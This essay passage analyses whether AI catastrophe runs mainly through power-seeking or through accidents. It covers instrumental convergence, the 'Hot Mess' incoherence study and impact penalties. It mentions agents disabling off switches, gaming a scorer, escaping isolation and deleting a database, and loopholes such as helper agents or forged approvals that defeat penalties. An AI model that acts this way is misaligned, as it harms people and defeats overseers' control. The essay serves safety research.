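| Permanent loss of control | Only if people cannot recover | Only if people cannot recover | Only if people cannot recover |

Covid-19, whose origin remains disputed, shows how easily an ordinary virus can pass the two lowest thresholds. The World Health Organization estimated that the pandemic had caused 14.9 million deaths by the end of 2021, and the International Monetary Fund put the lost output at $13.8 trillion by 2024. An accidental release of a similar virus would far exceed Carlsmith's trillion-dollar threshold. Even a blackout that stopped the whole American economy would have to last about 12 days to cost that much in lost output.

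A blackout that led to nuclear war could be far worse. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that a war between the United States and Russia could starve more than five billion people, because smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests. Other researchers expect much less smoke. If the higher estimate is right, civilisation might well collapse, although RAND would still expect survivors.

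Collapse is the threshold that matters most for Turner's conjecture. A collapse from which the survivors could never rebuild would be a catastrophe in his sense, even though nobody had taken control from them. Bales likewise counts an unrecoverable collapse as an existential catastrophe, along with extinction and permanent dictatorship. Nobody has good evidence about the chances of recovery. The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's people without ending its kingdoms, but those kingdoms did not depend on power stations as modern societies do.

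A critic can therefore point to plausible cases with millions of deaths, but most of them do not meet Turner's definition. The cases that clearly meet it would involve a disaster far larger than any on record.

### If an AI could not take power

Turner imagines a universe in two halves, with people in one and a misaligned AI in the other, so the AI cannot take power from the people. If power-seeking is what makes misaligned AI dangerous, the people should be safe.

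In Turner's version people are safe from the AI, but they could still start a nuclear war or catch a natural plague. *Extinction of the human species*, a research review, points out that some past cataclysms might wipe out humanity if they happened now. People may also care about what the AI does with its half, and Turner mentions an odd exception of this kind. Depending on how it makes decisions, the AI might commit in advance to ruining whatever people value in its half unless they run theirs to suit it.

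But the barrier between the halves would stop a poison, a virus or a power cut as well as power-seeking. It prevents both careless harm and takeovers, so the people's safety doesn't show which of the two was the danger.

A fairer test would keep the AI on the same planet and only stop it from gaining power. Suppose it can never get more machines or permissions, it cannot deceive anyone, and anyone can switch it off. An AI could not take over under these limits, but one in charge of a fleet could still put the wrong chemical in the sea, one running a grid could still cut off a missile-warning station, and one running a vaccine laboratory could still let a virus out. Disasters that kill millions would remain possible, and so would a collapse. Deliberate extinction of the kind RAND studied would be mostly ruled out, because the AI could not hide its work or acquire the means to pursue survivors.

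An idle asteroid-defence system is an exception, because it could let a large enough asteroid cause extinction without any follow-up. Asteroids the size of the one that killed the dinosaurs, about ten kilometres across, strike the Earth roughly once every hundred million years, so the AI would very rarely face one.

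## How much of the risk runs through each route

Turner's conjecture describes a tendency, so no single disaster can settle it. Judging it requires comparing the risk from AIs that seek power with the risk from AIs that don't. The risk from each route is the number of episodes multiplied by the chance that an episode becomes a catastrophe.

### A calculation with invented numbers

Suppose that careless AIs cause 1,000 serious accidents a year, each with a one-in-a-million chance of becoming a catastrophe. Suppose also that one AI a year makes a serious attempt to gain power, with a one-in-a-hundred chance of catastrophe. None of these numbers comes from data. On average, accidents would cause 0.001 catastrophes a year and power-seeking would cause 0.01, so accidents would account for about 9% of the risk (0.001/0.011).

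| Change to the example | Accidents' share of the risk |
|---|---|
| None | 9% |
| Twice as many accidents | 17% |
| One attempt to gain power every ten years | 50% |
| Chance per accident of 1 in 100,000 | 50% |
| Chance per accident of 1 in 10,000 | 91% |
| Chance per accident of 1 in 10 million | 1% |
| Chance per attempt to gain power of 1 in 10 | 1% |

A tenfold change in any input shifts the odds between the two routes tenfold, so the least understood input can move the result most. That input is probably the chance that an accident becomes a catastrophe, because people can count accidents but can't observe that chance before a catastrophe happens.

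A good safety record would do little to show how the risk divides between accidents and attempts to gain power. Ten years with 10,000 accidents and no catastrophe would rule out, with 95% confidence, only chances of catastrophe above about 3 in 10,000 per accident. If the chance were that high, accidents would account for 97% of the risk. Ten failed attempts to gain power would rule out, with the same confidence, only chances above about 26% per attempt. If the chance per attempt were 26%, accidents would account for 0.4% of the risk.

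The average also doesn't show where the risk lies. If 999 of the accidents could never become catastrophes and one, at a missile-warning station, had a one-in-a-thousand chance, the average would still be one in a million. Halving the number of ordinary accidents would then not reduce the risk of catastrophe.

Even if accidents made up a large share of the risk, that would not necessarily refute Turner's conjecture, because it does not cover blunders. But if blunders accounted for most of the risk, the conjecture could be true and still describe a minor part of the problem.

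### Why power-seeking might be the default

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gives a standard statement of the instrumental convergence thesis, the idea behind Turner's view. The thesis holds that a few intermediate goals would help an agent achieve almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

In 2021 Turner and colleagues proved a mathematical version of part of this. Their result about reassigning rewards, described earlier, covers both which action is best and how much power a state gives. For example, an agent might be able to shut itself down or enter a room on its left or right. It can't leave a room, but it can move around inside. Shutdown is a single state that leads only to itself. Each room also has a state where the agent can stay, plus other options, so at least as many ways of reassigning the rewards favour entering a given room as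 favour shutting down.

Thorstad gives an example in which shutdown is worth 3 to the agent, two states in the left room are worth 2 each, and two in the right room are worth 1 each. This agent shuts itself down. If the value of shutdown is swapped with that of a state in one of the rooms, the agent enters that room instead. Shutdown becomes less likely as the number of alternatives grows. If an agent could stay permanently in any of ten states, including shutdown, and its goal was equally likely to favour each of them, it would choose shutdown one time in ten.

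Turner and colleagues conjectured, by extrapolating from the theorem, that very patient optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others, but the theorem does not prove this.

### Useful power and catastrophic pursuit

Thorstad's main objection is that an AI could find power useful without pursuing it, and could pursue it without permanently disempowering humanity. The argument for catastrophe requires that last step. Like Carlsmith's employee who could steal from her company, an AI may have other values that outweigh the gain. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries, which seek power but don't destroy every competitor, perhaps because they care at least modestly about people elsewhere.

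Thorstad also denies that the theorem predicts how any particular agent will behave. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. He would rob her if those values were swapped, but it isn't mere luck that they aren't. Adding blackmail and murder to his options creates many more sets of values that favour crime, without making him any more likely to have one of them. An AI with some capacity for moral learning, trained in reasonably well-chosen conditions, might be just as far from having the values that the theorem counts.

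This is a good reason not to treat the theorem as a forecast. It is a weaker reason for reassurance, because it assumes that training usually works, which is the point in dispute. Tarsney, who defends part of the convergence thesis, argues that if agents tend to seek power by default, it is hard to be very confident before deployment that training has removed that tendency. He adds that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is more than enough to worry about.

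Thorstad has another argument that bears more directly on the conjecture. An AI that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but it might have no wish to disempower anyone. He argues that an AI would want to do that only if it cared far too little about human disempowerment, or cared so much about something else that achieving it would outweigh the loss. If most of the unaligned goals that people are likely to create resemble the green-tea goal, unaligned goals don't tend to be catastrophic by any route.

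If Thorstad's argument succeeded, accidents would make up a larger share of a much smaller risk. Suppose he persuaded everyone that the annual attempt to gain power had a one-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe instead of one in a hundred. The accidents' share would rise from 9% to 91%, while the total risk would fall from 1.1% a year to about 0.11%. A critic could then say that most of the danger had nothing to do with power-seeking, but only because the estimated risk from power-seeking had fallen so far.

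### Weaker biases and incomplete predictions

In *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that a superintelligent agent's desires are a random sample of all possible desires. An earlier draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, calls this doubtful because training an agent for a task may make it more likely to want to do that task. Gallow finds that an agent with random desires would have only a few biases, towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its present desires and keep more choices open later.

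Gallow uses "bias" to mean only that the agent is more likely to make a choice than if it picked at random. If the agent had 1,000 options, a bias could double one option's chance from 0.1% to 0.2%, and the agent would still almost never take it. Drawing on Gallow, Thorstad adds that disempowering people might even close off options, because it would leave the agent with fewer others to interact with.

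Defenders of the power-seeking argument can challenge Gallow's assumption that an agent's liking for one outcome is independent of its liking for others. In real goals, these preferences are related. An AI that wants paperclips will like millions of similar futures for the same reason, and control of factories would help it reach nearly all of them. Gallow's result is therefore weaker evidence about plausible goals than about random ones.

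Tarsney's results fall between the two camps. He proves that any agent with real preferences, choosing by expected value, will accept at least a small risk to reach a position that expands its options in every direction. Most choices don't include such a position. For example, an agent facing ten possible outcomes might have to either rule out one, leaving the other nine equally likely, or raise the chance of one to 25%, leaving the rest at about 8% each.

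An agent that dreads one outcome and is happy with all the others should rule that outcome out, which gives it a 100% chance of satisfaction instead of 92%. If the agent wants only one outcome, it should make that outcome more likely, which gives it a 25% chance of satisfaction instead of 11%. Neither kind of influence is simply more power than the other, so predicting which one an agent will choose requires knowing something about its goal.

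Seeking power also doesn't always mean taking it from others. Tarsney describes friends ordering a pizza together, each so deferential that any of them could choose the toppings. They all have complete power over the order at once. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't defer to one another.

Tarsney thinks power predicts behaviour best when an agent has a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. If he is right, each route's share of the risk should change as AI improves. While AIs have little chance of winning control and much to lose by trying, accidents may account for a larger share. Once an AI could plausibly succeed, the share from power-seeking could rise sharply, even if accidents stayed as common as before.

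### Turner's later view

Turner has since argued against the idea that instrumental convergence is a fact about reality rather than about AI psychology. He uses "psychology" to mean whatever affects how an AI decides what to do next, including its goals and habits of reasoning.

Rob Bensinger, who writes about the dangers of AI, holds one version of the idea Turner opposes. He thinks that if someone picked at random a plan that would succeed in an extremely ambitious project, such as building a working computer copy of a human brain, carrying it out would very probably kill everyone. Turner replies that an AI does not have to choose its plans at random. One that was averse to lying, for instance, might pass over a deceptive plan and keep looking. Whether an AI acts safely depends on its psychology, even though reality determines how much success it must give up to do so.

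A commenter defended the focus on plans by comparing them to gas in two equal containers joined by an open door. Almost no arrangement of the particles puts more than 55% of them on one side, which explains why someone who shuts the door will not trap more than 55%, even though a fast enough device could in principle sort the particles. The space of possible plans might explain disasters in the same way. But the person at the door isn't trying to sort the gas, whereas AI developers do try to influence which plans their systems choose. Whether they try hard enough is an empirical question.

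Turner was not arguing that advanced AI would be safe, and his point does not contradict the conjecture, because the conjecture already assumes an AI that picks whatever scores best. How much the conjecture matters in practice depends on how closely real AIs come to resemble such an AI.

### Whether capable AIs fail consistently

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure this. They asked whether AI models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by being a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal. Their method divides a model's error into bias, which is how far its average result is from the right one, and variance, which is how much its results differ from one attempt to the next:

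error = bias² + variance

Incoherence, now called "error-incoherence", is the share of the error that comes from variance. For example, suppose an AI should send 100 megawatts to a town and makes four attempts.

| Megawatts sent | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110, 110, 110, 110 | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| 100, 120, 100, 120 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 99, 101, 99, 101 | 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 0, 200, 0, 200 | 0 | 10,000 | 100% |

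Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, software bugs to fix, and questions about safety, such as how the model felt about being disconnected. They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question. For multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the formula suited to probabilities.

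On every kind of task, the models were more incoherent when they reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take more reasoning, so Hägele and colleagues also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were more incoherent but about as accurate.

As the Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became more coherent on easy questions, but stayed about as incoherent or became slightly less coherent on the hardest ones. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger models reduced bias faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

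Averaging several answers reduced the variance, as expected from statistics. In the second row of the table, averaging four independent attempts would cut the variance from 100 to 25 and the incoherence from 50% to 20%. But an AI can't average away an action it has already taken, such as cutting off a town's electricity.

Hägele and colleagues predict from these results that advanced AIs will sometimes cause "industrial accidents" and will be less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. In their blog post, they imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. If they are right, accidents will account for more of the risk than Turner's focus on optimal policies suggests.

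Hägele and colleagues also make an exception that matters for the environmental cases. If people train a model on the wrong objective, greater capability may remove its other errors and leave the flawed objective as the main problem. They thought their own tasks had no serious flaw of this kind, so their experiments could not test this possibility.

### What incoherence leaves out

RobertM argues in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that the definition of incoherence is misleadingly far from the word's ordinary meaning. Under that definition, a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would be almost completely incoherent even though it hardly ever went wrong, while a rock would be perfectly coherent. He also points out that in most of the experiments incoherence fell or stayed the same as models got larger. In the Gemma 3 family, for instance, it fell in four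 of five groups of questions. And a small model that fails to imitate the stepping program lacks ability, which is different from having the wrong goal.

A reply on the paper's behalf accepted some of this criticism. It said that the word "coherence" had caused confusion, that the experiments measured only whether errors were consistent across attempts, and that some of the writing overstated the implications for superintelligence.

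One commenter defended the basic idea, arguing that if AIs become very capable before their goals are right, an AI should know how to get what it wants and should fail in the same way each time. Inconsistent failures would therefore be some evidence against that danger. Another commenter noted that varied behaviour can be optimal. A good poker player, for example, deliberately bluffs at random, and this measure would count any resulting departures from a fixed target as incoherence.

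*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* questions the comparison between long and short attempts. For many questions, a long chain of reasoning may be able to justify more of the possible answers than a short one can. If so, the questions themselves would make long attempts vary more, whichever model was answering.

The measure also fails to separate accidents from power-seeking, because rare power-seeking always scores as incoherent. Suppose an AI does something forbidden in a fraction p of its runs, and each such run counts as an error of 1. The bias squared is p² and the variance is p − p², so the incoherence is 1 − p. In the AI Security Institute's tests, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs. If those runs were repeats of one task, its misconduct would be 79% incoherent, however purposeful each action was.

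Consistent errors can also come from a false belief rather than a flawed goal. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, shared a false belief about how the scorer worked. A mistake that many copies of a model share counts as bias, even though better information would correct it.

Most importantly for estimating each route's share of the risk, incoherence does not measure severity. The last two rows of the megawatt table have the same incoherence, but one describes a trivial fluctuation and the other describes swings between a blackout and a dangerous overload. Hägele and colleagues' results may help predict what kinds of error AIs will make, but they don't show how likely an accident is to become a catastrophe, which is the most uncertain input in the calculation above. The tests also used models from 2025, which developers have since surpassed.

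### How researchers divide the risk

Researchers' categories don't match the two routes neatly. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by a large Google DeepMind group that included Turner, divides severe risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Its example of a mistake is an AI that runs a power grid and overloads a line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. The group left mistakes out of its main plan because it expected ordinary safety engineering to reduce them. It judged mistakes to be the smaller problem but didn't measure how much risk they pose.

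In this scheme, "misalignment" covers both an AI that takes over and one that knowingly poisons the sea with equipment it already has. So an expert who attributes most of the risk to misalignment may not be attributing it to power-seeking.

Few probability estimates have been published, and they are old. In 2020, Turner gave the conjecture a 70% chance of being true, and in the same list he gave a 75% chance that agents trained by powerful reinforcement learning on arbitrary rewards would generally try to take over the world. He has since rejected the assumption that a reward function specifies what an AI wants, so these figures may not reflect his current view.

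In 2021 Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%, and in 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. He also gave a 40% chance that power-seeking would go on to disempower nearly everyone, assuming that the earlier steps in his argument held and power-seeking had already caused more than $1 trillion of damage. These figures cover only the power-seeking route, so its share of the total risk can't be calculated without a matching estimate for AIs that don't seek power.

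The share also depends on which disasters count. An accident is far more likely to kill a million people than to permanently end human control of the future. If each accident had a one in 10,000 chance of killing a million people and a one in a million chance of permanently ending human control, and power-seeking had a one in 100 chance of causing each outcome, accidents would account for 91% of the risk of mass death and 9% of the risk of permanent loss of control. These numbers are invented too, but accidents probably do account for a larger share of the risk of mass death, because survivors can rebuild after most accidents, while an AI that had taken control could stop them. Turner's conjecture is therefore much more plausible for the kind of catastrophe he defined than for disasters that kill millions but leave the survivors in charge.

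## What the cases mean for safeguards that limit power

Turner thought the conjecture suggested that designers could make an AI safe by penalising gains in power, without first working out everything people value. He called this approach attainable utility preservation. His thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), asks whether people who cannot yet fully align a very intelligent AI could still build one that has limited impact and does not seek power on its own.

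In the conceptual form, an AI earns reward for its task minus a penalty for how much its actions change its power. An AI told to make paperclips might make production slightly more efficient, but it would not build lots of factories or copy itself. It would only have to watch its own abilities, so it would not need a list of everything people want to keep. Turner suggested starting with a heavy penalty and easing it until the AI did something useful. He accepted that the penalty would hold back well-meaning AIs too, including one that people wanted to use against a dangerous rival.

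One reader objected that an AI could do something catastrophic, such as killing someone, without increasing its power. Turner replied by relying on his claim about agents, that an AI would generally have no reason to do this except to gain power. But the AI that loads its ocean-treatment fleet with the wrong chemical has another reason, and it gains no power that would trigger a penalty.

### The formula

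Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, turned the idea into a working method. An AI that takes action a in state s receives

R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a)/SCALE(s)

where

PENALTY(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

SCALE(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

R(s, a) is the reward for the task. The designers choose some auxiliary goals, which can be random. Qᵢ(s, a) is the AI's attainable utility for auxiliary goal i if it takes action a, and ∅ is doing nothing. The penalty adds up how much the action changes the AI's ability to achieve each auxiliary goal, compared with doing nothing. Dividing by SCALE expresses this as a share of what the AI could achieve if it did nothing, and λ sets the penalty's weight.

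The vertical bars make losses count as well as gains. An AI that breaks a machine may lose the ability to do what its designers really wanted, even after they correct its goal. Gains count partly so that the AI is heavily penalized for avoiding shutdown, since it can achieve far more while it is on than while it is off.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, instead penalise an agent for making states of the world harder to reach. Each state has a reachability of γ^N, where N is the number of steps the agent needs to get there and γ is a discount factor. A state the agent can never reach scores zero. The penalty is the average fall in reachability across all states, compared with a baseline such as doing nothing. Gains in the reachability of some states do not offset losses in others.

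### Three events under three penalties

In the earlier example, people and an AI start with three options each, and people lose two. The table shows the value of each penalty before any scaling. The last column gives the share of states of the world that the AI can no longer reach, assuming that each pairing of an AI option with a human option is one state and that the AI could at first bring about all nine.

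| Event | Gains in the AI's power | Any change in the AI's power | Lost states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.67 |
| Asteroid-like event | 0 | 0.25 | 0.89 |
| Damage that misses the AI | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |

A penalty on gains applies only to the seizure. A penalty on any change also applies to the asteroid-like event, and is three times as large there because the AI loses more in that event than it gains in the seizure. With the default λ of 0.67 that Turner and his co-authors used, and after scaling, the penalty would be about 0.07 for the seizure and 0.22 for the asteroid-like event. An AI that expected the seizure to bring more than 0.07 in extra reward would still go ahead.

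Neither of these penalties covers damage that leaves the AI's own options unchanged. The penalty on lost states does. It would penalize the AI for killing the life in a sea, for example, because the AI could no longer reach a state in which the sea is alive, even if it had no use for that state.

That protection takes a lot of computation. Krakovna and her co-authors compute reachability between every pair of states, so a world with 10,000 states has about 100 million pairs, and they say the exact measure is impractical for anything more complex than small grids. The measure also treats all states as equally important unless someone assigns them weights. And a penalty that counts only losses gives an AI no reason to accept shutdown, since staying on makes nothing harder to reach. In their experiments, agents with this kind of penalty disabled the off switch when losses were measured against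 a world in which the agent had never acted.

Like Turner's, this penalty is only weighed against the reward, so a large enough reward can outweigh it. Krakovna and her co-authors intended this, since an agent has to break eggs to make an omelette. But an AI with a large enough reward for reversing ocean acidification would also accept the loss of oxygen.

### Experiments in small worlds

Turner and colleagues tested their method in five small grids, where an agent could move in four directions or stay still for up to 20 steps. In one grid, the shortest path to the goal shoved a crate into a corner for good, and a slightly longer path did not. The other grids tested whether the agent would:

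- bump into a person
- disable its own off switch
- rescue a vase from a conveyor belt and then put it back to break
- stop a pallet on its way to a person.

An agent with no penalty failed three of the tests. The full version of the method passed all five, normally with 30 random auxiliary goals. A simpler version needed only five auxiliary goals to pass the crate test. With relative reachability, the agent failed two tests, disabling the switch in one and putting the vase back in the other. It put the vase back because its penalty compared the world with one in which it had never acted. The vase breaks in that world, so the agent could avoid further penalties by letting it break after collecting its reward. In a revised version of their paper, Krakovna and colleagues compared each action with doing nothing at that moment, and relative reachability then passed their own vase test.

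The simpler version of Turner's method failed the off-switch test because it looked only one step ahead. If shutdown is two steps away and the only auxiliary goal is to stay on, the penalty for disabling the switch now is 1. At the discount rate in these experiments, the penalty would be 250 if the method compared disabling the switch with actually being off. The full version simulated nine steps of inaction after each choice, but an AI would have to simulate months to notice the harm from a leaking virus.

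Larger tests used SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduced the game, cautioned that attainable utility preservation needed more research before anyone could use it in large, changing worlds. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested the method in SafeLife with a single auxiliary goal, which a neural network derived from 100,000 steps of random exploration. The agent earned reward for creating or removing certain cells, and the researchers measured how much it disturbed green cells, which its reward ignored.

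| Task | Side effects, compared with an agent without the penalty | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | Slightly higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | Similar |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |

When the researchers raised the maximum λ from 0.1 to 0.5, the agent became more cautious, and at higher settings it stopped moving. They also warned that an agent could still make serious mistakes while learning.

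Apart from the off-switch test, these experiments measured side effects rather than attempts to gain power. They are modest evidence that Turner's method can reduce careless damage, which a penalty only on gaining power would probably not prevent. The method reduced damage because its auxiliary goals concerned the whole visible world, so wrecking a crate or a green pattern changed how well the agent could achieve them.

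### The trouble with doing nothing

Both methods can use inaction as the standard of safety, which suits a robot crossing a room better than an AI that people depend on. Krakovna and her co-authors describe an AI driving on a winding road. If it did nothing, the car would crash and the coffee inside would spill anyway, so the AI incurs no penalty for spilling it. An AI that has to adjust a power grid constantly is in a similar position, and the idle asteroid-defence system would never incur a penalty, because it does nothing.

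Inaction is also a poor standard once a hazard has escaped. Daniel Filan raised a related example with Turner on AXRP. An agent opens a door to leave a house, and the wind will break a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. Compared with doing nothing, closing the door now changes the future, so the agent is penalized for preventing damage it was about to cause. An AI that had let a virus out could likewise be penalized for containing it. Turner had no clean solution, since the same rule stops an agent from undoing the good effects of its work, for example by killing people after curing them of a disease.

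### Penalties for a much more capable AI

In 2020 Turner tried to adapt the penalty for a superintelligent AI. He worried that such an AI would find loopholes in any auxiliary goal. For example, if the penalty measured only the AI's ability to survive, the AI could build a machine that limited how long it survived whenever it tried to use its new resources to survive longer. It could then gain power for other purposes without being penalised. He proposed instead penalising increases, but not decreases, in the AI's ability to achieve its main goal.

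This change closes the loophole, but a commenter pointed out that it also stops the penalty from detecting side effects. If an AI's main goal has nothing to do with the sea, killing everything in the sea does not change how well the AI can achieve that goal. So the version of the penalty that best fits the conjecture does the least to prevent the harms in the critics' environmental cases.

It also has loopholes. Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, argued that an AI could build a helper that pursued the AI's goal while restricting the AI itself. The AI's measured power would stay low while the helper's power grew.

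By 2021 Turner was less hopeful about restraining very capable AIs this way. He told AXRP that even if designers could reliably set how much impact an AI could have, competing firms would each be tempted to set it a little higher. The approach also didn't address the risk that training would give an AI a different goal from the one its designers specified.

### A penalty for language-model agents

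Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapted the formula to language models. Several weaker models, called overseers, score each action a stronger model might take. The penalty is how far those scores differ from the scores for a cautious alternative, so it no longer measures power. After each step, the method adjusts the weight on the penalty:

new λ = λ + η × (loss − α)

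Here the loss is 1 if the action did harm and 0 otherwise, α is the rate of harm the designers will tolerate, and η is the size of each adjustment.

They tested this on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventures in which players can lie, steal and hurt people to get ahead. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 oversaw it. In one game, with no penalty, the rate of avoidable ethical violations was 21.5% and the average reward was 54. With a target of 10%, violations fell to 10.9% and the reward to 49. With a target of 5%, they fell to 6.2% and 39.5. In a separate coding test, the method kept the rate of deliberately flawed code close to the target, but the agent solved fewer problems.

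Overman and Bayati say the method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes. This follows from how the method updates λ. With their settings of η = 0.1 and α = 0.05, a harmful step raises λ by 0.095 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.005, so 19 harmless steps cancel one harmful step. An AI that ran a grid safely for years would therefore face less and less restraint until the disaster happened. The guarantee also assumes that the cautious alternative is harmless, which is not true of an asteroid defence that does nothing.

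### Matching the safeguard to the cause

For steady harm, restricting access lowers the maximum damage an AI could do, and requiring a delay or a person's approval gives people time to respond before the damage starts. Hazards that spread need physical containment.

| Case | Safeguard aimed at the cause | When a limit on power gain would also help |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful advice about the ocean | Independent review and staged trials | The AI misleads people to get its remedy used |
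| A fleet that people put under the AI's control | Approval for each new substance | The AI acquires ships or refuses a recall |
| Error or flawed goal in a power grid | No control over critical sites, which have their own supply | The AI takes over other equipment |
| Idle asteroid defence | A second system and realistic drills | Never, if the AI accepts replacement |
| Leak from a laboratory | Barriers that the AI cannot override | The AI obtains samples by deception or hides the leak |

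Restricting access is the simplest remedy when people know which permissions are dangerous. Replit restricted its agent's access after the agent deleted Lemkin's database, and a hard cap on orders could have kept Knight Capital's loss small. A penalty for gaining power does not replace such limits, because it does not reduce the access the AI already has.

Access limits are harder to set when the danger lies outside the system. Cutting power to a warning station looks reversible because an engineer can close the switch again, but restoring power would not undo a war that followed. Setting the right limit requires knowing that the station depends on that line. Requiring a person to approve every switching decision would not solve this, because that person might not know either, and in an emergency like the 2003 blackout there might be no time to ask.

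Approval and delay suit the ocean case better, because nobody needs to treat a whole sea quickly. Before anyone built the factories, a trial in an enclosed bay could reveal that a catalyst was using up oxygen. But a waiting period reveals only harms that appear before it ends and that someone looks for. CFCs, for example, would have passed any few-year trial that tested only for poisoning and fire.

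Reviewers also need their own evidence. If two people each miss one dangerous plan in ten, and their mistakes are independent, together they miss one in 100. If both rely on the same misleading summary from the AI, they may still miss one in ten.

The door of a laboratory steriliser could stay locked until a separate thermometer showed that the waste had been hot enough for long enough. The lock would work equally well whether the AI made a mistake, ignored whatever left the building or wanted to release the virus. The equivalent for malware is a network with no outside connection, although the Anthropic tests show that one wrong setting can leave a connection open.

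It remains important to limit an AI's ability to gain power, because an AI that acquires extra access can undo the other safeguards, as OpenAI's agents did when they got around their isolation. Restricting the access they were originally granted could not have worked unless something also stopped them from gaining more.

A safeguard can block a specific action instead of penalizing power in general. A laboratory AI could defeat an approval rule by forging a single signature, which would barely change its average ability to achieve many goals. Keeping the signing key out of the AI's reach would protect the rule better than a general penalty on power.
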